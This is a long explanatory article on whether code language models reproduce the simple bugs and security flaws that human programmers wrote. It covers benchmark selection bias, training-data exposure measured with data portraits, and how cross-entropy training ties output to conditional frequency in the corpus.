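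Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers, a mix of students and professional developers, to classify 300 completions. The volunteers agreed with the score on 84% of them, but on only 74% (76 of 103) of those the score rated as closer to the fix. This matters because Guo and colleagues relied on the score for 57% of the completions they classified as correct or buggy, since those were not exact matches.

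The low threshold makes the labels even less reliable. A completion can differ from both versions in more than half of its characters and still receive a label, and which version it resembles more may then be close to random. Random labels would produce roughly equal numbers of correct and buggy completions, which is what Guo and colleagues found. GPT-4o wrote five times as many exact fixes as the tiny CodeGen model, so a measure of correctness should separate the two clearly, but their shares of correct completions among those classified were almost the same, at 49% and 47%. When the researchers varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.6, the share stayed between 40% and 57% for nearly every model and setting.

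Guo and colleagues' exact matches are more informative, and the result also holds on newer code. When they repeated the test on ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023, GPT-4o wrote 212 exact matches for the fixes and 117 for the bugs. On Defects4J, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 76 exact matches for the fixes and 65 for the bugs.

### Newer models and coding agents

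Al-Kaswan and colleagues repeated the original test in 2026 with the same 16,899 pairs and five newer open models: Mellum-4B, SmolLM3 and three sizes of StarCoder2. They drew five completions for each prompt and recorded whether the set included the bug, the fix, both or neither. For every model, more sets included the bug but not the fix than the fix but not the bug.

The three StarCoder2 models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, behaved almost identically, so the improvement with size in CodeGen does not occur in every model family. SmolLM3, whose training included a large amount of ordinary text, matched either version less often than the other models.

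All five models are small, and nobody seems to have published the same test for the strongest models of late 2025 or 2026. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) suggests that as models improve, low-level bugs become less common and errors of logic and meaning make up a larger share of the rest. If so, the newest models probably write fewer simple bugs overall, but that doesn't show whether they write the buggy or the correct version of lines that programmers got wrong.

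The closest evidence on more capable models concerns security flaws and coding agents, which are programs that let a model search a project, edit its files and run its code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 features that programmers had first implemented with a security flaw and later corrected. They removed each feature from its project and asked an agent to write it again from a description. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked for the original flaw. Testing behaviour avoids the problems of comparing text, because a correct solution can pass however it is written.

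An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced a working feature in 57% of cases, but 79.3% of those were insecure. With Gemini 3 Pro in the same agent, 37% of the features worked, and about two thirds of those were insecure. In one task, Claude 4 Sonnet had to rewrite the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. Unlike the secure version, its function returned immediately when an account had no usable password, so an attacker could measure the difference in response time and work out which usernames exist.

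Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, object that Zhao and colleagues start from the project as it was shortly before the fix, when the programmer may have written the flaw long before, in a different version of the project. Chen and colleagues instead traced each flaw to the commit that introduced it and gave the agent the project as it stood just before that commit. They could confirm the origin of only 254 of the 4,993 flaws they began with, and ended with 105 tasks in C and C++. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 23.8% of the tasks both correctly and securely.

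The same objection applies to Jesse and colleagues, who also took their prompts from the code as it stood just before the fix, so the prompts may contain code that the programmer had not yet written when the mistake happened. Chen and colleagues also distinguish between repeating the programmer's flaw and adding a new one. They run a program that triggers the original flaw, then scan the new code for other warnings. A ratio of bugs to fixes does not count new mistakes.

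These tasks involve much more code than a simple bug. Solutions in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark average 175 lines, and an agent can make a mistake on any of those lines. The results still suggest that even a very capable model can repeat human mistakes when researchers test it only on tasks where humans made them.

### What happens when every test item is a mistake

Apart from the ordinary lines that Guo and colleagues added, every line in these tests is one that a programmer got wrong, because researchers found the lines by looking for fixes. The programmers who wrote them would therefore score zero fixes. Equally skilled programmers writing the same lines again would get some right, but that would not be evidence that they were better programmers.

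An invented example shows how much this selection matters. Suppose a body of code has 1,000 trap sites, where programmers make a particular mistake 60% of the time, and 1,000,000 ordinary sites, where they make one 0.01% of the time. Programmers write each site once, and someone eventually finds and fixes every bug. The repositories then record 600 bugs from the trap sites and 100 from the ordinary ones, and a benchmark collects all 700.

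At each site, a model that mimicked programmers perfectly would be just as likely as a programmer to write the faulty version. The table shows this model's expected results on the 700 recorded bugs.

| | Trap sites | Ordinary sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites in the code | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Human error rate | 60% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Recorded bugs | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Mimic, sampling: bugs | 360 | about 0 | 360 |
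| Mimic, sampling: fixes | 240 | about 100 | 340 |
| Mimic, greedy: bugs | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Mimic, greedy: fixes | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With sampling, the mimic repeats the bug at 60% of the 600 trap sites and at almost none of the ordinary ones, so its ratio of bugs to correct lines is 360 to 340, or about 1.06 to 1. With greedy decoding, it always writes the likelier version, which is the bug at every trap site and the correct line at every ordinary site, so its ratio is 6 to 1. But across all the code, the mimic makes an error at only 0.07% of sites with sampling, the same rate as the programmers, and at only 0.1% with greedy decoding.

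A ratio of two bugs to one fix lies between those results. If the bug and the fix differ in a single token, the same mimic would reach that ratio at a temperature of about 0.32. Its error rate over all the code would be less than 0.08%, though someone who saw only the ratio might think it was two in three.

The ratio also depends on the human error rate at the trap sites. If programmers made errors there 30% of the time, the benchmark would contain 400 bugs. A sampling mimic would score 0.29 to 1, and a greedy one would repeat none of the bugs. The model would copy the programmers equally faithfully in both cases. This could partly explain why the same CodeGen model did so much better on Defects4J than on ManySStuBs4J.

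Errors at ordinary sites, however, hardly affect the ratio. Suppose a second model behaves like the sampling mimic at the trap sites but makes errors at 1% of the ordinary ones, a hundred times the human rate. It would make about 10,600 errors across all the code, compared with the mimic's 700. But the benchmark includes only 100 ordinary sites, and the model would get about one of them wrong, so its ratio would still be 1.06 to 1.

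### What the ratio can and cannot support

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) tested Copilot at 153 places in C and C++ projects where a programmer had introduced a security flaw. Copilot wrote exactly the flawed code in 35 cases and exactly the fix in 31. Three experienced programmers then examined the remaining suggestions, which brought the totals to 51 with the flaw and 39 with the fix. Because the study used only places where a programmer had made a mistake, it is easy to misjudge from these results how models compare with programmers.

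In one of Copilot's successes, the programmer's original error closely resembled a simple bug. A function declared two variables, `device_idx` and `target_idx`, and the programmer checked that the first had a value but forgot to check the second. Copilot checked both, as the later fix did. The two declarations just above the check were a clue that the function needed both values.

Asare and colleagues included only places where a developer had made an error, so the human error rate in their sample is 100%. They concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers because it repeated only a third of the flaws, but almost anyone would have a lower error rate than 100%. Jesse and colleagues make a similar inference when they credit Codex with avoiding 13% of the simple bugs in their dataset. In the invented example, the sampling mimic avoids almost half of the recorded bugs even though it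 is no better than the programmers it copies.

Zhao and colleagues warn that if users accept every solution that passes the ordinary tests, about 80% of those solutions will contain a security flaw. That figure applies to features that a programmer has already implemented insecurely. It may be too pessimistic for programming in general, and nobody can apply it there without knowing how often agents write insecure code on other features.

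The ordinary lines in Guo and colleagues' study partly fill this gap, but they do not give an error rate either, because GPT-4 may have written equally good code when it failed to reproduce a line. To estimate how often a model writes simple bugs, researchers would have to sample lines at random, including many that programmers got right, and check whether each completion works.

The ratio is more useful for comparing models or prompts on the same lines with the same decoding settings. The selection is then the same for both, so CodeGen's fall from 1.94 to 1.30 reflects a real difference in what the models write on those lines. Any such comparison should also give the separate counts of bugs and fixes, since both increased in CodeGen's case. Mislabelled pairs, in which the original line was not a mistake, can also raise the ratio.

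The exact matches also show that models often make the same mistake as the programmer, as Davinci did 4,452 times. This is less surprising where there was only one obvious way to go wrong. The JCommon function, for example, had only two paths, so a model that picked the wrong one would match the programmer's bug exactly, whether or not the bug was in its training data.

The ratio therefore cannot show whether a model produces the bugs because they are common in the corpus. The perfect mimic repeats bugs because programmers usually write the faulty version at the trap sites. But a model trained only on correct code could also write `p1`, through a tendency to repeat the line above, and both models could have a ratio of two to one.

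## What would it mean for frequency to be the cause?

A bug can be common in a corpus in three different senses, and they can point in opposite directions. An invented example shows how. This Java code adds up a list of prices:

```java
int n = prices.length;
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) {   // faulty
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {    // fixed
    total += prices[i];
}
```

Java numbers the items of an array from 0, so the last of `n` items is number `n - 1`. The faulty loop goes on to item `n`, which doesn't exist, and the program crashes. The two versions differ only in a comparison operator, so this is a simple bug.

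### One faulty loop, counted three ways

Verbatim frequency counts only exact copies of the faulty code. Counting the loop line alone would be misleading, because `for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)` is correct in a program that prints every number from 0 to `n`. Each copy counted has to include the line that reads `prices[i]`, since that line makes the loop wrong.

Pattern frequency also counts the same mistake with other names, such as a loop that runs while `k <= count` and reads `scores[k]`.

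The corpus contains places where a programmer has stored an array's length and then writes the condition of a loop over that array. The conditional frequency of the bug is the share of all such places where the condition uses `<=`.

Suppose a corpus contains the faulty loop 500 times word for word, or 10,000 times counting versions with different names, and has 10 million places that call for such a loop. Using the larger count, the bug's conditional frequency is 0.1%, so a model that followed it would nearly always write the correct loop despite thousands of bad examples. A mistake in calling an obscure library might occur only seven times, but if programmers wrote that call ten times in all, the mistake's conditional frequency is 70%.

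Conditional frequency depends on which contexts count as similar. The older n-gram models have an exact rule for this, which Hindle, Barr and colleagues, in *On the Naturalness of Software*, wrote out in 2012 for sequences of four tokens:

```
p(a4 | a1 a2 a3) = count(a1 a2 a3 a4) / count(a1 a2 a3 *)
```

The asterisk stands for any token. In the price example, the three preceding tokens are `0`, `;` and `i`, so this model would pool loops over arrays with loops that correctly count up to `n`. A model that also uses `prices.length` can separate the two. Different models therefore get different conditional frequencies from the same corpus.

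Copying whole statements from the training corpus is unlikely to account for most of what a model writes. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, searched the full 334-billion-token training corpus of the Pythia models. Pythia-12B predicted the last token of a sequence better when the sequence was more frequent in the corpus. But when the model wrote freely, 93% of its ten-token sequences occurred nowhere in that corpus. Even with greedy decoding, the figure was 69%. The corpus is mostly English, and code may be more repetitive, but the median simple bug is 25 tokens long, much longer than the sequences in these results.

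### Why training reproduces conditional frequency

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that comes next in the corpus, over all N tokens:

```
loss = -(1/N) × sum of log p(token | preceding tokens)
```

Consider all the places where one particular context occurs. In a share q of them the next token is `<=`, and in the rest it is `<`. The model has the same input each time, so it must give `<=` the same probability p each time. Its average loss at these places is:

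```
L(p) = -q log p - (1 - q) log(1 - p)
```

The slope of this function, -q/p + (1 - q)/(1 - p), is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest when p equals q. The same holds for more than two possible tokens. To minimise the loss, a model must reproduce the conditional frequencies of its corpus.

If programmers wrote `<=` in 70% of these places, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the correct `<` a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 3.23. Pretraining minimizes this loss, so it favors the first model even though the second would write the correct operator more often.

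No real model reaches this minimum everywhere. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues for a weaker property, calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. If a model gave too much probability, overall, to the outputs it rated likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should correct this in a sufficiently flexible model.

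Calibration does not guarantee the right probability in each context. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is also calibrated. A code model that could not tell loops over arrays from other loops might give `<=` the same average probability in both. It would be calibrated but would still write faulty loops over arrays far more often than programmers do.

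### Where real models depart from the counts

The argument assumes that the same context occurs many times. A prompt of several hundred lines probably occurs at most once in a corpus. Even short contexts are a problem for plain counting. Hindle and colleagues note that with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a model of three-token sequences has a trillion probabilities to estimate. Small samples are also unreliable. If programmers get a line wrong 70% of the time, ten examples of it could easily include five errors or nine instead of seven.

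Large language models generalise from one context to another, in effect treating some contexts as similar. Thousands of correct array loops elsewhere in the training data may outweigh a few faulty ones in code like the prompt. Generalisation can also produce a bug that never occurred in that context.

Later training weakens the link further, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for code that works instead of minimising cross-entropy on the corpus. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The loss argument therefore applies most directly to base models, and it is compatible with a coding assistant whose error rate is far below that of its corpus.

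### What removing faulty code would do

Suppose a corpus has 100 similar contexts, 70 followed by the wrong loop condition, `i <= n`, and 30 by the right one, `i < n`. A developer removes some of the faulty cases and trains a new model, which reproduces the remaining proportions exactly.

| Faulty cases removed | Faulty left | Correct left | Errors with sampling | Errors with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
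| None | 70 | 30 | 70% | always |
| 50% | 35 | 30 | 54% | always |
| 60% | 28 | 30 | 48% | never |
| 90% | 7 | 30 | 19% | never |

With sampling, each removal lowers the error rate a little. Removing half of the faulty cases halves the odds of an error, from 70:30 to 35:30, but lowers the error rate only from 70% to 54%. With greedy decoding, the error rate stays the same until the developer has removed more than four sevenths (about 57%) of the faulty cases. The error then disappears because the faulty cases are in the minority.

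Filtering can therefore have no effect on greedy output until it passes a threshold. A team that removed half of the faulty code and tested the new model with greedy decoding would see no improvement, and might wrongly conclude that frequency was irrelevant. Measuring the probability of each version would avoid this mistake, because the probability of the bug would have fallen by 16 percentage points.

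The threshold also depends on the filter's precision. If the filter that removes 60% of the faulty cases also removes 10% of the correct ones, it leaves 28 faulty cases and 27 correct ones, so greedy decoding still produces the bug every time.

In a context where only 20 of the 100 cases are faulty, greedy decoding never produces the bug, so filtering cannot improve its result. With sampling, removing half of those 20 cases would reduce the error rate from 20% to 11%. A real corpus contains many contexts with different shares of faulty code. These contexts would reach their thresholds at different points, so a greedy model's overall error rate could fall gradually even though each context switches abruptly.

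When mistakes take several forms, the correct version can be the most common one even if most cases are faulty. If the 70 faulty cases consisted of 25 with `i <= n`, 25 with `i < n - 1` and 20 with `i < n + 1`, greedy decoding would choose the correct `i < n`, which appears in only 30 cases. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, warns that a model can seem to prefer correct answers for this reason alone. Simple bugs with only one obvious wrong version, such as `p1` for `p2` in JCommon, aren't split this way, so the wrong version can more easily outnumber the correct one.

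### Faulty lines are usually the surprising ones

Frequency can produce a bug under greedy decoding only if the faulty version is more predictable than the correct one. Research on the predictability of code suggests that faulty versions are usually less predictable.

Hindle and colleagues trained n-gram models on ten Java projects and on English texts, then measured the cross-entropy of text they had held back. Cross-entropy measures how hard each token is to predict. A value of 2 bits corresponds to a choice among 4 equally likely tokens, and 8 bits to a choice among 256. English was just under 8 bits at best, while Java was much lower, under 2 bits in some cases. Much of the difference comes from the punctuation and keywords that Java requires.

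Syntax was only part of the explanation. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine, their code was always harder to predict than held-back code from the first project. Each project has its own names and conventions, so a line that is normal in one may be unusual in another.

Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016), in *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code*, asked whether faulty lines stand out against these habits. They collected 7,139 bug-fixing commits from ten Java projects and labelled a line faulty if a fix deleted or changed it. For every file, they trained an n-gram model on the rest of the project and added a store of sequences from the file itself. Faulty lines averaged 6.21 bits per token and other lines 5.34. The difference was statistically clear but small, and the two groups overlapped a great deal.

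The difference was larger for small fixes. When a fix deleted only one line from a file, the faulty lines were about 2 bits more surprising than ordinary ones, so the model gave their tokens roughly a quarter of the probability. The corrected lines were about 1.6 bits less surprising than the faulty ones. Ray and colleagues think the difference is smaller in large commits because they include lines unrelated to the bug.

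One of their examples comes from Netty, a library for network programs. A programmer had called `setSuccess` where the code needed `trySuccess`. The same file used `trySuccess` three times and never used `setSuccess` in a similar place. The fix made the line 4.6 bits per token less surprising. A model that followed the pattern in the rest of the file would have written the correct call.

Another Netty bug shows the opposite:

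```java
if (maxHeaderSize <= 0) {
    throw new IllegalArgumentException(
        "maxHeaderSize must be a positive integer: "
        + maxChunkSize);    // faulty
        + maxHeaderSize);   // fixed
```

The programmer had copied the statement from a check on `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the last name. The project already contained the copied text, so the faulty line scored only 2.7 bits and the corrected one 8.4. For an n-gram model, which uses only a few neighbouring tokens, the bug was the common version. A model that related the error message to the variable in the condition above it would have good evidence for `maxHeaderSize`.

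Larger models also tend to assign lower probability to faulty code than to correct code. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that most correct code had a lower perplexity than its faulty counterpart. A method based on this difference located the faulty line in about 82% of cases on one set of programming problems and 53% on another.

### Why reproduced bugs look as natural as fixes

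Jesse and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their study, Codex's completions had similar log-probabilities whether they matched a known bug or a known fix, and lower ones when they matched neither. They concluded that it may be hard to train Codex to detect or avoid simple bugs, because it assigns both versions similar probabilities.

That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison included only completions that Codex had produced, one for each prompt. Suppose Codex gives the bug a probability of 60% and the fix 20% at one prompt, and the reverse at another. If it writes the bug at the first prompt and the fix at the second, each completion has a probability of 60%. The comparison would then show no difference between bugs and fixes, even though one version was three times as likely as the other at both prompts. A researcher would have to score both versions after the same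 prompt to find out whether Codex gives them different probabilities.

The findings of all three groups are therefore compatible. Code is predictable on average. Lines that programmers later corrected tend to be less predictable than other lines, but the two sets overlap in predictability. The bugs that a model writes are mostly predictable ones, because a model tends to generate code to which it assigns high probability.

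The lifetimes of the bugs are consistent with this. Ray and colleagues found that bugs fixed within nine months were clearly more surprising than those that lasted longer. Fixing a short-lived bug made the code about 2.7 bits less surprising, but fixing one that had lasted more than two years did not necessarily make it less surprising. This may be why Codex tended to repeat the longer-lived bugs in Jesse and colleagues' test.

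If so, frequency could explain a good share of the bugs that models reproduce while explaining little about simple bugs in general. In most places where a programmer made a simple mistake, the correct line would be more common than the buggy one, so a model that chose the more common line would write correct code.

### Imitated errors and unlearned ones

The same distinction arises outside programming. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) separates two reasons why a language model gives a false answer. The first is that the model has not learned the task well enough, as when GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). The second is that the false answer is likely under the distribution of the training text. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood. One example is GPT-3's statement that people who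 crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, a popular misconception.

TruthfulQA predicted that scale would affect the two kinds of error differently. A larger model learns its training distribution better, so it should make fewer errors of the multiplication kind and more imitative ones. Larger models did tend to be less truthful on the paper's 817 questions. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

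The choice of questions makes this result harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong, and 437 of the questions are those left after they dropped any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. This biases the test against that model in particular, much as a benchmark made only of human bugs is biased against a model that copies humans. The models are also five years old and had little of the later training that current assistants receive.

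The prediction for code is that imitated bugs become more common as models grow, while bugs that come from poor understanding become rarer. The CodeGen results fit both parts of the prediction, since the larger models wrote more of the known bugs and also more of the fixes. Model size alone therefore does not distinguish between the explanations here.

### When the context points to the wrong answer

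A model can also produce a common bug for reasons unrelated to how common it is. For example, the prompt may suggest the wrong line. Suppose the price function begins with a correct loop over the days of a month, `for (int day = 1; day <= n; day++)`. A model that tends to repeat nearby code may then write `<=` in the next loop too.

This explanation predicts that the error will depend on the prompt. If a researcher rewrote the first loop's condition as the equivalent `day < n + 1`, the faulty `<=` should become less frequent in the second loop, although the corpus and the task are unchanged. If a researcher created the iterator for `p2` first in the JCommon function, a model that copies the line above would write `p2` twice, even if no programmer had ever made that mistake. If frequency were the only cause, a model's mistakes should resemble the mistakes in its corpus.

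The remedy would also differ, because a model can learn from correct examples to repeat nearby code, and removing faulty code from the training data would not prevent this.

### When the model lacks the information

Sometimes the prompt does not determine the answer. If a function receives `n` as an argument with no explanation, `n` might be the number of prices or the position of the last one. The loop condition should be `i < n` in the first case and `i <= n` in the second.

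A model in this position should make mistakes in both directions, including `<` where the programmer needed `<=`. More information should reduce the errors, whereas filtering should only shift them from one version to the other. The comment that helped Codex so much in Jesse and colleagues' test may have helped by adding information. Another model had written it from the corrected code, so the comment could describe an intention that the rest of the prompt left unclear.

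Kalai and Vempala show that missing information causes errors even when the training data contain no mistakes. They consider arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, that can't be inferred from other facts. The share of these facts that occur exactly once in a corpus is a good estimate of the share of a new sample that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements absent from the corpus. Most of that probability goes to falsehoods, because far more of these statements are false than true and the model cannot distinguish between them. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

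Code contains arbitrary facts too. In the earlier example of swapped arguments, `NetAddress` takes two port numbers in an order that its programmer chose. A model that has never seen the class can only guess the order. But in the loop over prices, a rule determines the correct operator, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to fail on facts that follow a rule. A model trained on a perfectly clean corpus might therefore still make many mistakes about a project's own functions, but few about loop bounds.

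But their formula does not give a rate for such mistakes, because it needs many wrong alternatives for each right one. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, while a call with two arguments has only one wrong order. The version by Kalai and colleagues subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong answers from the guaranteed error rate, so it guarantees nothing when there is only one wrong answer. *Innovation* (2026) also notes that, without an extra assumption about the probabilities of facts, the original bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

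Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for choices between a few options. Their example is a model that predicts each word from only the two before it. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model is given only "out of" in both cases, so it is wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common, even after training on perfect text. An n-gram model that is given only `0; i` has the same difficulty with loops. A modern model has a much longer context, but it can fail in the same way if it does not use the relevant part.

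### When the model imitates the surrounding code

Programmers who make one mistake in a file may be more likely to make others. A model that predicts code well should therefore give faulty lines a higher probability after code that already contains mistakes. This is a form of conditional frequency in which the context includes the quality of the file as well as the few lines before the gap.

This explanation predicts that adding an unrelated mistake to the prompt, such as a wrong variable name in an earlier function, will make `i <= n` more likely, and that tidying the prompt will make it less likely. Neither edit changes the information needed to write the loop. A count of faulty loops in the training data would not predict either effect.

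*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* gives only indirect support for the idea that models imitate bugs. As its title states, code models do badly when the start of a program contains a possible bug. But the completed program can fail because of the mistake already there, even if every line the model added was sensible. To test for imitation, a researcher would have to count the new mistakes in the added lines and compare that count with the number the same model makes after a bug-free start.

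## Does what a model saw in training predict which version it writes?

A code model's training data partly predicts whether it writes a known bug or its fix. Models reproduce the bug most often when their corpus contains the faulty code but not the fix. They also write more known bugs than fixes when the corpus contains neither version, so copying cannot be the only cause. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found this by looking up 16,899 bug-fix pairs in The Stack v2 and testing models trained on it. They call the presence of code in the training data "exposure".

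Such a test needs models with public training data, and there are few. Of the 50 best models on EvalPlus, a ranking of code models, Al-Kaswan and colleagues found only two with open data, both instruction-tuned versions of StarCoder2. They tested the three StarCoder2 base models, which were trained on The Stack v2, and two others, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, for which much of the training code came from it. Mellum-4B was also trained on undisclosed data. SmolLM3 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens of public text, including GitHub issues and question-and-answer pages. People sometimes quote faulty lines on such pages, so SmolLM3 could have seen a bug that isn't in The Stack v2, though the researchers think this unlikely.

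### How to look up a line in a corpus

Searching terabytes of text for every bug and every fix would be slow, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues used data portraits, which Marone and Van Durme introduced in *Data Portraits* (2023). A data portrait is a compact record of which short strings occur in a corpus, and it does not keep the text itself.

The record is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, a program computes several positions in the row, each with a different hash function, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, the program computes its positions the same way and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the string is not in the record. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but other strings may have set the same bits by chance.

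To save space, the program cuts each file into consecutive pieces of 50 characters and adds only those pieces. A search then has to check every 50-character window of the query, because the cuts could be anywhere. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters contains at least one whole piece, but a shorter passage may not, so the search can miss it.

Many simple bugs are shorter than 99 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks, which the method ignores. Al-Kaswan and colleagues padded these bugs with code from both sides. Padding on one side only would have allowed a match that covered the neighbouring code and none of the bug.

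### More fixes than bugs in the corpus

Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Versions in the corpus | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits from bug to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Fix only | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Bug only | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

The corpus therefore contains the fix for 27% of the pairs and the bug for 19%. Programmers had corrected all of these bugs in the original projects years before The Stack v2 came out, so many of the faulty versions probably come from copies that nobody updated.

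These figures are relevant to an argument Jesse and colleagues made about Codex. They reasoned that any test code leaked into Codex's training data would mostly have been the fixed version, because the fixes were public before OpenAI collected the data. Yet both Codex models wrote about twice as many bugs as fixes.

The Stack v2 partly supports Jesse and colleagues' assumption. Among the pairs with at least one version in the corpus, 80% have the fix there, but 58% have the bug there too. If Codex's corpus was similar, exact copies would have favoured the fix, though less strongly than Jesse and colleagues supposed. Knowing which versions were in the corpus would not lead us to predict that Codex writes two bugs for every fix.

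### Errors in the grouping

A match in the portrait does not always show which version the corpus contains, because the matching 50-character window may miss the characters that differ. In a 99-character query, every such window includes the middle character, but windows near one end miss characters near the other. The faulty JCommon line has 47 characters without its spaces, and the digit that should have been `2` is the 24th, the middle one, so any match would include it.

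The Netty bug from the previous section is harder to identify, because the wrong name, `maxChunkSize`, is close to the end of an 86-character statement. In about 32 of the 50 possible alignments, the matching piece would stop before the part that differs. The search would then count both the bug and the fix as present, even if the corpus held only one of them. Some of the 2,169 pairs in the "both" group probably belong in one of the single-version groups.

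False matches are another problem. Al-Kaswan and colleagues give the filter's false positive rate as 0.1%, but a Bloom filter's rate normally applies to each lookup. A 99-character query takes 50 lookups, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. For a query this short, a single match is enough to count as exposure. Five percent of the 11,286 pairs in the "neither" group is about 550, which is half the size of the "bug only" group. Longer statements need more than one match, so the true number of false matches should be lower, but it could still be large. False matches make the groups more alike, so the real effect of exposure may be stronger than the measured one.

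It is also unclear how closely the portrait matches each model's training data. The portraits that Marone and Van Durme built take up about 3% as much space as the text they cover. At that ratio, the 90-gigabyte portrait of The Stack v2 probably covers around 3 terabytes, much less than the full 68 terabytes. The two smaller StarCoder2 models learned from 17 of the corpus's languages, and the largest from more than 600. A line in the portrait could therefore be missing from one model's training data and present in another's.

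The grouping also records only whether a version is present. A corpus counts as "both" whether it has one copy of a bug and 200 copies of its fix or the reverse. The researchers found snippets with dozens or hundreds of copies, but a portrait is poorly suited to counting them because, if the cuts fall at the same place in two copies, both produce the same piece and the filter records it once. For the first version of The Stack, *StarCoder* (2023) describes a full search index alongside the portrait, and recommends the portrait only as a quick first check. A similar index for The Stack v2 would let researchers count the copies of each version, which a test of verbatim frequency requires.

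### What the models wrote

Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave each model up to 2,048 tokens of the code before the faulty statement. Whether the training corpus contained only the bug, only the fix, both or neither, more prompts led every model to the known bug but never the fix than to the fix but never the bug. The share of prompts that led only to the bug was highest when the corpus contained only the bug and lowest when it contained neither version. When the corpus contained only the fix, StarCoder2 wrote the fix slightly more often, and SmolLM3 wrote it little or no more often. When the corpus contained both versions, StarCoder2 reproduced bugs about as often as when it contained only the bug.

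Exposure to a bug is therefore associated with a clear rise in that bug, while exposure to a fix is associated with little change. If a model just repeated whichever version it had seen, the two effects should be about equal. The number of copies may explain the difference. Years after a fix, the faulty version survives mainly in code that people have copied, perhaps many times, whereas the fix can be in the corpus because of a single up-to-date file in the original project. The "bug only" pairs may therefore have more copies than the "fix only" pairs, but the grouping doesn't show this because it records only whether a version is present.

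Fixes also tend to be longer than the bugs they replace, since many add a condition or an argument. A model has to get every token right for a completion to match, so a longer line is harder to reproduce.

### Which version was more probable

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also gave each model both versions after the same prompt and compared the token probabilities. This avoids the weakness in the earlier comparison by Jesse and colleagues, which covered only the lines that Codex generated. Al-Kaswan's team took 1,109 pairs from each of the two single-version groups to keep the samples equal in size.

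The table gives the share of pairs in which each measure favoured the fix for StarCoder2-7B.

| Measure | Fix only | Neither | Both | Bug only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 62% | 57% | 51% | 44% |
| Average token probability | 60% | 54% | 49% | 38% |
| Lowest token probability | 68% | 76% | 73% | 78% |
| Highest token probability | 58% | 63% | 65% | 70% |

Measured by perplexity, a model's preference between the bug and the fix depends on which version was in its training data. StarCoder2-7B favours the fix in 57% of the pairs where neither version is in the corpus. That share is 5 percentage points higher when only the fix is present and 13 points lower when only the bug is. With about 1,100 pairs in a group, chance alone would usually move a share by no more than about 3 points, so the 13-point drop is much larger than chance would usually produce. SmolLM3 shows a similar drop,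 from 56% to 44%, when only the bug is present, but its share is no higher when only the fix is present (54%).

Al-Kaswan and colleagues report that Mellum-4B's perplexity still favoured the fix in 58% of the "bug only" pairs, which would make it an exception, but this figure is almost certainly a mistake. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so both measures must favour the same version in every pair. By the geometric mean, Mellum favoured the fix in only 47% of those pairs. Its two perplexity figures for the single-version groups are also identical to its figures for "both" and "neither", which suggests that someone copied them into the wrong table.

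StarCoder2-7B slightly favours the fix by perplexity in the "neither" group, yet writes more bugs than fixes there. The difference in length is one possible explanation. Suppose a bug has 10 tokens and a perplexity of 1.3, and its fix has 14 tokens and a perplexity of 1.25. The probability of the whole line is then 1.3^-10, or 7.3%, for the bug and 1.25^-14, or 4.4%, for the fix, so sampling would produce the bug more often despite its higher perplexity.

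A count of preferences also gives every pair the same weight, including the many pairs in which both versions are so improbable that the model would almost never write either. Most completions that match one of the versions come from pairs in which one version is quite probable, and in those pairs the more probable version may more often be the bug.

### Does the lowest probability measure correctness?

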